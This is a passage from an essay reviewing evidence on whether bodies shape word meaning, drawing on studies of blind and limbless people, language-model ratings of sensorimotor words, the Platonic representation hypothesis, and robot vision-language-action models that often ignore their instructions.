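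A later study by Judy Kim and others tested knowledge of facts about colour separately from understanding of how colour works. It compared 20 blind and 19 sighted people, as Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as the common colour of a banana, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and two books to differ. They also made similar predictions about invented objects that none of them could have seen or heard about, such as a green gem from an imaginary island, used to supply power. According to the National Eye Institute, the senior author, Marina Bedny, takes this as evidence against the view that people who cannot see something learn only shallow facts about it.

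A blind person who does not know that bananas are yellow is probably missing a fact about bananas rather than giving "yellow" a different meaning. That person would accept correction from someone who can see, as most people do about things they have never come across. But a blind person cannot pick out the yellow card from a pile by looking. In Harnad's terms, blind people can learn "yellow" by "theft", through other words, but not by "toil", through their own sensory experience. The capacity claim predicts this limit, which remains even if they can talk about yellow well.

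Blind people may also find it harder to apply words to events than to compare words. In Bedny and colleagues' ratings, they compared verbs for manner of movement, such as "hobble" and "strut", much as sighted people did. But in *Lack of Visual Experience Affects Multimodal Language Production*, blind Turkish speakers mentioned manner less often than sighted speakers when describing movement. This may be because it is hard to tell from the sound of someone moving whether to say "hobble". Or blind speakers may be following the habits of Turkish, whose speakers often leave manner out. Repeating the study in English, whose speakers mention manner more, would help to separate these explanations.

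Some people have a different version of a sense, which is closer to the situation of a robot with an unusual camera. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind participants linked colours to emotions much as others did, whether they read colour words or saw patches of colour. This suggests that people draw on what they know about colours more than on what they see at that moment. The colour-blind participants still had some colour vision, so the study tests a small difference in perception.

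### When one source of meaning is missing

Supporters of embodied concepts can accept most of these findings if a concept rests on many sources. The concept of a hammer may draw on the feel of swinging one, the sight and sound of other people using one, what hammers are for, and years of talk about them. Someone who has never swung a hammer lacks one source but has the others, and so still has most of the meaning. *Dissociation between Semantic Representations for Motion and Action Verbs* describes this middle position, in which people combine bodily and symbolic representations, making their concepts richer and more fault-tolerant.

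The position also explains why normal performance in people without a limb proves less than it may seem to. If two sources carry the same information, losing one may cause no visible harm, even though both normally contribute. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes this point about people born with facial paralysis who recognise expressions efficiently. They show that efficient recognition doesn't require the ability to make the expressions, but other people might still use their own faces to help.

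A defender could use the same reasoning to explain away any normal result, so the position needs a prediction that could fail. One such prediction is that losing a source should do the most harm where the remaining sources carry little of the same information. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) calls a concept "remappable" if people usually learn it through vision but can also learn it through another sense, as with size and shape. No other sense can substitute for vision in learning colour, and Kim and colleagues found the largest gap there. The moving-dot results also fit the prediction, since the displays remove most of what vision normally provides and people without arms then do worse than people with arms.

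These results count against the meaning claim. If the body is one source of knowledge among several, and the others can usually make up for what it doesn't provide, then it influences what someone knows without fixing what the words mean. The results leave more room for the learnability claim, because learning "yellow" through conversation may take longer or leave more gaps than learning it by sight, and ratings from educated adults cannot show how long the learning took.

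### How far the comparison with robots goes

These people differ from one another much less than the Vermont robots do. The man who cannot use a hammer can see other people hammering, knows how it feels to push and lift with his feet, and has heard and used the word for decades. Even the woman with neither arms nor legs sees, hears and speaks. People who are blind from birth walk around, handle things and feel the weight of what they carry. If Harnad is right that someone can learn the rest of a language from about a thousand well-chosen words, each of these people probably has more than enough experience to ground that many, while a ball whose only sensor measures the angle of its pendulum almost certainly does not.

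Human evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that every bodily difference changes the meanings of related words. But it cannot establish how much of a body is enough to understand them, because no study can remove most of a person's senses and movements at once and leave their language in place. The people studied also have similar brains, with the same inherited ability to learn a language, whereas the 2019 robots had five hidden neurons.

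The participants also grew up among people who could answer their questions. One remark from a friend would correct a blind adult who thinks hippos have fur, because the adult already understands "hippo", "fur" and "skin". The quadruped that walked off when it first received "cease" had only a list of 300 scrambled numbers and no way to ask what they meant.

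## What language models learn about bodies from text alone

A language model trained only on text has neither limbs nor senses, so it is a more extreme case than a person born without hands or sight. It has also trained on more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Researchers can use such models to measure how much information about people's bodily experience writing contains. The Vermont argument depends on the answer, because a robot's movements can match the structure of an embedding only if the embedding reflects something about how bodies sense and move.

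### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists measure this side of word meaning by asking people to rate words. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of 39,707 English words and phrases from 3,500 people. One questionnaire covered how much people experience each concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is happening inside the body). Another covered how much they experience it by acting with the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the torso, the mouth or throat, and the rest of the head. Answers ran from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("greatly"), and averaging them for each sense and body part gives each word 11 numbers.

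Those 11 numbers form a vector, as counts of neighbouring words do. *Sensorimotor distance* uses them to calculate the distance between each pair of concepts, about 800 million pairs in all. A robot researcher could use these distances in place of word2vec distances to test whether a robot's behaviour matches human bodily experience rather than human writing.

The ratings record which parts of the body a word involves, but not what those parts do. "Forward" and "backward" presumably involve the legs about equally, so a robot could not use the ratings to work out which way to go. A single rating also blends the different senses of an ambiguous word. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* addresses this by having people rate such words in context.

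### Asking language models about hands and feet

For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four language models to rate about 4,400 of these words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The models first replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers changed the question from "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings ...".

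For comparison, the models also rated words on seven features that do not refer to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. The human ratings came from the Glasgow Norms, a survey of 829 people. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

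| Kind of feature | Number of features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensorimotor | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Body parts | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared structure by calculating the distances between words from each model's and each person's ratings, then using the same kind of rank correlation as the Vermont group to measure how well the two sets of distances agreed. In the two OpenAI models, agreement was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.21 lower for the body parts. In the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between senses and body parts. Only the OpenAI models therefore show a clear stepwise fall from non-sensorimotor features to senses to body parts.

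Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap between language models and people on movement: people may seldom write about the bodily side of actions, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. GPT-4's results make the second explanation less convincing. Its ratings for hands and arms agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with one another, and it fell only slightly short for feet and legs. GPT-3.5 was far behind people on both. GPT-4 has no body either, so it should not have closed most of the gap if a model could learn about movement only by moving.

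Training on images might explain the improvement. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in the gains. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides being trained on images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

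Models may also score high because they saw the Lancaster ratings, which are public, during training. For this reason, *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses simple word embeddings instead of large language models to test how much bodily information Chinese text contains. Xu and colleagues collected most of their ratings from 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones, so those models' low scores do not show the limit of what a model can learn from text.

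The original questionnaire showed people a picture of the body. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) omits the body-part ratings because most of the models it tests cannot take pictures as input. Xu and colleagues instead described the picture in words.

### Reading the ratings off word vectors

A language model's vectors may contain information that is missing from its answers. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, therefore tried to predict the Lancaster ratings directly from word embeddings. They trained programs on 70 per cent of 34,110 words and phrases and tested them on held-out words. One program found the five training words with the most similar vectors and averaged their ratings, giving closer words more weight. Another was a small neural network.

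With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predicting the average rating for every word gave an average squared error of 0.028. With word2vec, the kind of vector the 2019 robots received, the five-neighbour program reduced the error to 0.015 and the neural network reduced it to 0.016, so the vectors accounted for nearly half of the variation in the ratings. On the original scale of 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about 0.84 of a point to about 0.61. A network using vectors from BERT, an early language model, beat the simple average on all 11 dimensions, including the five body parts.

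This result supports the first step of the Vermont argument better than anything in the robot experiments. The five-neighbour program uses only the similarity between vectors, so words that are close together in word2vec must tend to involve the same senses and body parts. However, the program needed nearly 24,000 words that people had already rated. Those ratings serve the same purpose as the anchors a robot needs, and the Vermont robots had five or six anchors.

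Gupta and colleagues also tested nonsense words, which is where they found significant correlations in 6 of 11 dimensions. They generated pronounceable strings such as "sweadles" and "crilollering", and used the BERT version of their program to predict which sense or body part each would bring to mind. Then 281 students picked the three words out of seven that seemed most related to a given sense or body part, such as hearing. The students' choices correlated most strongly with the predictions for interoception (0.73) and hearing (0.69), followed by the torso (0.57) and the hand and arm (0.43). The correlations for the foot, the head and the mouth were not significant. The students had never seen these words, so the test measures what spelling suggests to English speakers, and a weak result for "foot" does not mean that the vector for "kick" lacks information about feet.

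### Whether pictures help

If text leaves out part of people's experience, training on pictures might supply some of it. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared models that all began as BERT. One, SimCSE, was then trained on a million sentences from Wikipedia. Another, MCSE, was trained on the same sentences and on 83,000 captioned photographs.

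Bavaresco and Fernández compared the distances between 320 nouns for objects and events in each model with the distances in a set of human ratings on 48 features, such as colour, sound and hand action. The correlation was 0.52 for SimCSE, which learns from text alone, and 0.45 for MCSE, which also learns from pictures. BERT itself scored 0.53. The text-only models also matched brain scans more closely than MCSE did, using scans of 36 people reading the nouns. After the researchers removed what MCSE shared with SimCSE, what remained of MCSE's distances did not correlate with the brain data.

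The gap between models with and without pictures narrowed for names of objects, as one would expect if models learn something about visible things from pictures. The models were small, though, and Bavaresco and Fernández warn that newer ones may behave differently. All the words were nouns, so the study did not test how a model represents commands such as "jump".

Other experiments suggest which facts models can learn from pictures. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, gave models sentences that implied a detail without stating it. For example, a sentence about an eagle in the sky implies that its wings are spread, while one about an eagle in a nest implies that they are folded. The main model they tested, ImageBind, linked such sentences to pictures with the right shape or colour. It did not reliably pick up how large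 a bottle would look from where the listener stood, how loud a crying baby would be at a given distance, or which way up an object would be. Unlike an object's shape and colour, apparent size and loudness depend on where one's body is.

### Why text and images might converge

Some researchers think that the kind of data matters less and less as models improve. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks trained on different data are converging on a shared model of the world. Their argument, as Ramidi and Scharp reconstruct it, goes like this:

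1. The world consists of events, and photographs and sentences are two ways of recording them.
2. Some events occur together more often than chance would predict. One can measure this by the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)), where P(a, b) is the probability of events a and b occurring together.
3. If recording loses no information, this measure comes out the same whether one calculates it from photographs or from sentences.
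4. Common training methods push the inner product of two vectors towards this measure.
5. So a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences end up with the same geometry, except that one may be rotated relative to the other. Rotation changes no distances.

Suppose mountains appear in 1 per cent of scenes, trails in 2 per cent, and both together in 0.5 per cent. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.02 per cent of scenes, so they occur together 25 times as often as chance would produce. If the argument is right, one network will place the words "mountain" and "trail" close together, and another will do the same with pictures of them.

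Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structures agree but reject the idea that they reveal the fundamental nature of reality. The word "dragon" has much the same place in English and Portuguese embeddings, close to the words for serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. They attribute the agreement to the human experience behind both texts and photographs, which they also think helps give words their meaning. They therefore suggest that the agreement could answer the symbol grounding problem.

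The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It has no experience of coconuts or catapults, so it can't understand one islander's instructions to another for building a coconut catapult. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could make an embedding of its own pictures, search for the transformation that best fits it to the islanders' words, and work out what a coconut looks like. That would be a gain, but it requires a camera, and the octopus couldn't learn from a picture of a coconut how to build a catapult with eight arms.

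The evidence for convergence is much narrower than the conclusion about meaning. Researchers have measured how well distances within two embeddings agree, or how well a simple transformation turns one embedding into the other. In one study that Ramidi and Scharp review, a program correctly matched images to categories 51 per cent of the time without any paired examples, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Others compare text with speech, smells, satellite pictures or brain recordings, but none of the studies they review includes a robot's movements. Newman's objection also implies that agreement in structure would not settle what either embedding refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis.

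Step 3 is the weak point when the argument is applied to bodies. Recording loses no information only if different events always produce different records. A ball whose single sensor measures the angle of its pendulum registers almost nothing of what happens around it, so the argument gives no reason to expect its sensations to match the structure of language. Read this way, the argument predicts that bodies with poorer senses will match that structure less well.

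Ramidi and Scharp similarly caution that people usually take photographs from human eye level, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. The shared structure may therefore reflect the world as human bodies encounter it, and it might be a poor fit for a robot that crawls along pipes and senses by touch.

### Tests of convergence that include movement

Recent studies have begun to include movement. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent in a small grid world to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". The agent had six actions, including turning left and going forward, and learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations. The agent's network began with no knowledge of language, so its vectors for the instructions came entirely from learning to act on them.

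Milano and Nolfi then compared these vectors with those of language models. For each instruction, they listed its nearest neighbours in both embeddings and counted how many appeared in both lists. With 15 neighbours per list, the agent's lists overlapped with those of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek by about 70 per cent. They take this as evidence that language and action share a semantic structure.

A much simpler possible explanation is that the embeddings agree because both group instructions by opening phrase. The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, such as "go to" and "avoid", with 18 coloured objects, so each instruction shares its opening phrase with 17 others. The third column of the table gives the agreement expected between two embeddings that only group instructions this way, in random order within each group.

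| Neighbours compared | Agent and Llama | Two embeddings sorted only by opening phrase | Agent and random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | 4% |
| 10 | 47% | 59% | 8% |
| 15 | 70% | 88% | 13% |

The real agreement follows the same pattern at a slightly lower level, so a shared tendency to group sentences that have words in common could explain it. Milano and Nolfi shuffled the instructions to check that the agreement was not due to chance, but shuffling also destroys this grouping. Comparing Llama with an untrained copy of the agent's network would show how much the agent gained from learning to act.

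The two embeddings agreed on the nearest neighbour of only 4 per cent of the instructions. They would have agreed on at least a third if both had placed instructions that require the same behaviour, such as "go to the red ball" and "move towards the red ball", closest together. The Vermont argument needs instructions with the same meaning to lie closest together, and in at least one of the embeddings they do not. The study also used only one agent, so it could not show whether a different body would have matched better.

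*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the body matters. It measures whether episodes that a model represents similarly, based on images and text, also involve similar paths of the robot's hand. Across three families of models and on real robots, models whose representations matched the hand paths better tended to succeed at more tasks. The relationship weakened when the researchers used movements from a mismatched body, as expected if a useful match depends on the particular body. But the comparison is mainly between models, and some other advantage, such as a clearer representation of the scene, might explain both the better match and the better performance.

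Two other studies involve action in a more limited sense. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that different vision networks become more alike when researchers use them in programs that predict how a scene will change. This held across five simulated control tasks, but the study compares ways of seeing, not ways of moving. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that models of text and images also converge in how they "act on" their representations, meaning how those representations change the words a model produces. In one test, researchers took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and inserted it into a model that describes pictures. The second model then named a different object in the part of the picture where they had inserted the vector. The two models therefore use their shared structure in compatible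 ways, which is better evidence than matching distances, but the test did not involve physical movement.

### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé give a less generous account of what text-trained models have learned. They compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, and can also look at the world directly. A language model turns the question into tokens, produces more tokens, and leaves a person to interpret them. An answer is sound when

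P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the person's situation, including the question, P_AI(h) is the set of claims in the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. The airline Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy that the company did not have.

Floridi and his co-authors argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People ground words through experiences such as seeing snow or grasping a cup, then write about them, and the models learn patterns in that writing. They give the example of "grasp". A model can learn from text that the word goes with "hand" and "object", while a person also knows how it feels to adjust their grip or to be too weak to hold something heavy.

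If they are right, a robot that matches a text embedding is matching a record of human experience. The match can still be useful, because a robot that responds similarly to "walk" and "stroll" benefits from what people know about walking. But the robot would get that similarity from the text instead of discovering it itself, and a robot with a body unlike a human's would be matching a record made by people with different bodies.

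Floridi and his co-authors extend the argument to robots, which they say process data from sensors without having the kind of experience people have. This part is much less persuasive. A robot's camera records what is in front of it, and the picture changes when the robot moves, with no author in between. Human nerves also carry signals that stand for things outside the body. Floridi and his co-authors accept that a system with its own causal links to the world would have a partial solution, and that it is contentious whether richer links could ever amount to real grounding. They think robots lack experience, which no measure of structural match could detect.

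### Grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, by Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan, agrees that symbols need a link to something outside themselves, but argues that this need not be the physical world. Ma and Narayanan define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values that depend on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. An agent that works on the internet is not embodied, but it is grounded because it can act, observe the result and learn from it.

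One thought experiment involves a program meant to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell software, compare what each product earns and adjust its plans, asking a human to do the steps it can't. Such a program could ground "delete" by removing a file and finding that it is gone. A robot with no access to files could not ground the word that way, even if it had good hands.

This moves the question from the body to what a system can sense and change. A body is one way to sense and change things, and the capacity and learnability claims have counterparts for software. The meaning claim becomes harder to defend, because if an agent can ground words without a body, a body's shape can't be what gives words their meaning in general. It might still matter for words about physical action.

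For words such as "heavy", "push" and "spill", Ma and Narayanan's position comes close to the learnability claim. They reply to the objection that physical intuition needs a body by saying that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true of a program that sells software, but a robot asked to carry a full cup of coffee does need it. They also argue that a system could in principle learn about gravity from images alone, but admit that this would be extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to do it.

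## Robots that share one language model across many bodies

Engineers now run robots with models that learned language before being connected to a body, and often use the same model for robots of different designs. The meaning claim, that a body's design fixes what a word can mean to the system that has it, gives a reason to expect problems with this arrangement. The Vermont robots can't show whether such problems occur, because each of their controllers learned to connect words with movements from scratch.

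### Scoring what a robot can do

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, an early system that kept language and body in separate components. Each of the robot's skills has a control program that carries it out, a short description such as "pick up the can", and a learned value function that estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current scene. A language model takes the user's request and gives each description a probability of being a sensible next step. SayCan multiplies this probability by the value function's estimate, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.

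Suppose someone tells a robot that the coffee has spilled. The language model might give "switch on the vacuum cleaner" a probability of 0.5 and "pick up the sponge" 0.4. If the robot cannot work the vacuum cleaner, the value function might give that skill 0.01 and the sponge 0.9. Multiplying each skill's two scores gives 0.005 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.36 for the sponge, so the robot picks up the sponge. A robot without an arm would get a low score for the sponge too.

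SayCan therefore implements the capacity claim as a component of the system. The robot's body affects which step it takes, but the language model would give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.4 on any robot.

*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a more recent system that also chooses from a list of skills, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each entry records what the skill should change, when it applies, which programs can carry it out and how to check the result. The system checks the effect of one skill before it chooses the next, and a skill counts as done when the right change has happened, whatever movement produced it. The system succeeded in 99.9 per cent of trials on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and 92.4 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instructions.

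### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model does not need a list of skills. It is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, survey how these models work. In outline:

1. A vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of text and pictures, turns the images and the instruction into vectors.
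2. A second part, the action decoder, uses these vectors to produce a chunk of target positions covering the next half-second to two seconds.
3. Motor controllers, which run up to a thousand times a second, turn each target into force.
4. The model takes new images and computes the next chunk, which takes it 50 to 300 milliseconds.

The model learns by imitating recordings of robots that people steer through tasks by remote control. Each recording comes with a description of the task. Some models have trained on more than a million recordings from dozens of kinds of robot.

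Pooling these recordings is difficult because the same numbers can mean different things on different robots. If two arms have links of different lengths, setting their joints to identical angles puts their grippers in different places. Zhang and Deng explain that engineers therefore often record small movements of the gripper relative to its current position, such as two centimetres to the left, which make sense on any arm. But errors accumulate, because each movement starts from wherever the last one actually ended.

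### Where the body enters

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Ego-0*, give their model an explicit description of each body. For each robot, this is a vector computed from a file that lists its joints and links. They give the vector only to the action decoder, so that the vision-language part does not depend on the body. They trained the model on about 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data and 1,480 hours of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint.

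Human movements are also converted into the robots' format. The wrist's position is treated as the gripper's position, and the distance between thumb and palm as how far the gripper is open. During training, the model learns a single body vector for all people.

The vision-language part is not fully separated from the robot's body, because it still receives pictures from the robot's cameras. If the arms are in view, it could represent the body. Researchers could check this by training a simple classifier to identify the robot from that part's internal activity.

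Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*. In one experiment, they retrained only the action decoder of π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence. They gave the decoder a separate representation of each joint, information about which joints connect, and details such as how far each joint can turn. Average success on three simulated tasks with a Franka Panda arm rose from 19.7 to 47.4 per cent. The vision-language part did not change, so the gain came entirely from the part that produces movement. However, representing the joints separately was enough to reach 36.0 per cent, without any information about how they connect. Success on one task, putting a cube in a bowl, fell from 18.3 to 5.7 per cent.

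Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested more varied arms in *RoboMorpher*. They generated arms with different link lengths and joint arrangements, and trained a network to relate 40 million combinations of arm and joint angles to the positions of the links. A vision-language-action model that used this network succeeded in 23.3 per cent of trials across the generated arms, compared with 7.9 per cent for a model that predicted joint angles directly. When they left out the link positions, success fell to 5.3 per cent. No arm completed any of the stacking tasks.

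These results fit the learnability claim, but the hard part was working out how to move a particular arm, which is a problem even for a robot that receives no words.

### Matching different bodies

A model can also learn from many bodies if it can recognise when two robots are doing the same thing. In *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict joint or gripper commands along with boxes around the relevant objects, a phrase such as "move left and down", or the path the gripper would trace across the camera image. That path looks much the same whichever arm produces it.

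The models trained on simulated data from three arms, then on 50 demonstrations per task from each new robot. Predicting the gripper's path helped most. On two physical arms, a model trained on all three kinds of prediction made 28 per cent more progress through its tasks than one trained on the same data without them. Without the extra predictions, adding data from other bodies improved performance by only 7 per cent over training on the new robot's demonstrations alone. In simulation, transfer was weakest to an arm whose gripper had not appeared in the earlier data.

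Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, used language to match the movements of people and robots. Their system compresses the change between two video frames into a short code. When it learned these codes only by reconstructing the later frame, clips with similar backgrounds got similar codes, whatever was happening in them. Jin and colleagues therefore gave the clips descriptions such as "grasp the cup", and measured how similar the descriptions were with a text embedding. For a human clip i, they compared its similarity to every robot clip j in the batch in two ways, and trained the system to reduce

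L = cross-entropy( softmax(s_text(i, j)), softmax(s_code(i, j)) )

Here s_text is the similarity of the two descriptions and s_code the similarity of the two codes. The softmax turns a list of similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and the cross-entropy is smallest when the two lists of probabilities match. Training therefore makes the codes of a human clip and a robot clip more similar when their descriptions are similar. A separate part of training ties the robot codes to the robot's real motor commands, and only the human codes change to fit the robot codes.

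Jin and colleagues tested the result by taking a human clip, finding the robot clip with the most similar code, and checking whether both showed the same task. The tasks matched 3.8 per cent of the time without the descriptions and 34.2 per cent with them. Picking a clip at random would succeed 1.7 per cent of the time, and searching by the descriptions themselves 55.0 per cent. The codes captured verbs less well. Both hands were doing the same actions in the two clips only 17.0 per cent of the time, compared with 66.4 per cent when searching by description.

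Human video also improved a physical robot, a wheeled humanoid with two many-jointed hands. It succeeded in 43 of 80 trials (53.75 per cent) with a tenth of the human recordings of four tasks, and in 58 of 80 (72.5 per cent) with all of them. This is a more convincing physical result than the Vermont group got in 2019, when simulated behaviour transferred poorly to its wooden quadruped.

SALA's training in effect rewards structural match. The Vermont group asked which bodies happen to move in ways that fit an embedding, whereas Jin and colleagues changed how the system represents movements until they fitted better. This suggests that training can partly repair a poor match. In simulation, leaving out the alignment lowered success from 48.6 to 36.8 per cent in varied scenes. But the pattern came from the text, so the agreement is not evidence that people's and robots' movements share the structure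 of language on their own. The method could also have the same problem with opposites if the text embedding places "open the drawer" close to "close the drawer".

### Robots the model has never controlled

The hardest test of sharing is zero-shot transfer, in which a trained model controls a new body with no further training. *LAP* (2026) describes a model trained to express movements in language. The researchers tested it on three robots absent from its training data: two arms of other makes and a Franka Panda with an unfamiliar gripper and camera position. Its average success rate was above 50 per cent, about twice that of the best competing model. Performance with the usual training methods collapsed on the new robots, which the paper attributes to those methods' dependence on the control conventions of particular bodies.

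*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) reports results on some of the LIBERO tasks when the Panda arm was replaced by the xArm7, which also has seven joints. On tasks about spatial relations, three models succeeded in 61.2, 68.5 and 74.3 per cent of trials without further training. *LM-X* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 80 per cent of trials on two tasks with a robot that was not included in its general training, but only after additional training on those tasks.

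A model therefore loses much when it moves to a new body. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys these losses and defines the embodiment gap as the work that remains before a shared model, representation or set of data can produce movement on a particular robot. Plans and the meaning of instructions often carry over, but engineers still have to connect them to the new robot's skills, match the model's outputs to the robot's controls, and get the robot to make stable contact with objects and recover from mistakes. For example, a hand with fewer fingers needs a different grasp to "lift the cup", even though the goal is the same.

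Three researchers sorted 21 systems or groups of methods by what they share and by where most of the remaining work lies. All three agreed about what was shared in 16 cases but about the remaining work in only 10, so the second classification depends more on judgement. They did not place the main remaining work in stopping safely or recovering for any of the 21, which they attribute to researchers paying little attention to these problems.

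### The case against the meaning claim

Suppose one model controls a six-jointed arm and a seven-jointed arm, and both are told to put the cup on the plate. The vision-language part processes the sentence through the same connections for both arms, and the action decoder then produces different movements. The results of Suzuki and colleagues and the survey by Domae and colleagues both suggest that engineers share the vision-language part across arms and work mainly on the decoder and the controls. This seems to count against the idea that an arm's design fixes what "cup" or "put" can mean to the system, because one would then expect each arm to need its own language part.

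Someone who thinks the body shapes meaning can reply that meaning belongs to the whole system, including the decoder, so "put" still means something different to each arm. But then every difference in movement counts as a difference in meaning, and no experiment could test the claim.

The more serious reply is that these models may not use the words in their instructions. A robot facing one cup and one plate could put the cup on the plate because its training recordings always showed that in such a scene. The model would then do the same on any suitable arm, and its success would not be evidence that it understood "cup".

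### Taking the words away

Several studies support this reply. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with the instructions hidden succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials over 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same kind of model trained with instructions. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot trained to put salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty space.

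Fang, Feng and colleagues (*When Vision Overrides Language*, 2026) tested three models on LIBERO with and without instructions. They then gave the models instructions for other feasible tasks in the same scenes and recorded whether each robot did the task it was given or the one it had practised there.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
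|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so the robots would probably have failed more often even if they had followed the words, but that cannot explain why they did the old task so often. Removing the old task's object from one group of scenes, with the same instructions, raised average success at the new tasks from 20 to 40 per cent, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from what they were told to do.

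The result was different on LIBERO-Goal, a part of LIBERO in which all ten tasks take place in the same kitchen scene, so the picture does not show which one to do. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded about 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from doing one of the ten tasks at random.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used that kitchen in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* to test what an instruction controls. They used the same 200 starting arrangements of objects in every test and changed only the words. The table shows the results for two versions of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's general robot model, one tuned for the kitchen by NVIDIA and the other by Jang and colleagues.

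| Instruction | Outcome counted | NVIDIA's version | Jang and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| the usual task | did that task | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| another task in the same kitchen | did that task | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| none | did some task anyway | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| an impossible action | did some task anyway | 73.0% | 61.0% |

When the instruction named another possible task, both versions did it as reliably as the usual one. Without an instruction, they did these other tasks by chance only 3 to 5 per cent of the time, so the words of the instruction determined which task they did.

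These findings are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues if training data determine whether a model relies on its instructions. A model can do well from the pictures alone if it has always seen one task per scene, but it has to use the instruction if it has seen ten tasks in the same scene. *CAST* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers added descriptions of other things the robot could have done in each recorded situation, and instruction following improved by 27 per cent. The model trained this way succeeded twice as often as the ordinary one when distracting objects were present.

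So in many models the words do have no effect on what the robot does, but this is a fault in their training, and a better-trained model can have the same body. Because of this fault, success on a new robot is weak evidence about meaning unless researchers change the words as well as the robot.

### Rewording the instruction

Researchers often test understanding with a paraphrase, which resembles the Vermont group's held-out words. Models do fairly well with paraphrases. *CogACT2* (2026) lists results for four models on the part of LIBERO-Plus that varies the instruction, ranging from 80.8 per cent for π0.5 to 86.4 per cent for ABot-M0.

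A model can score well on paraphrased instructions even if it ignores the instructions entirely. A good score is therefore evidence of understanding only if the model also changes its behaviour when the instruction names a different task.

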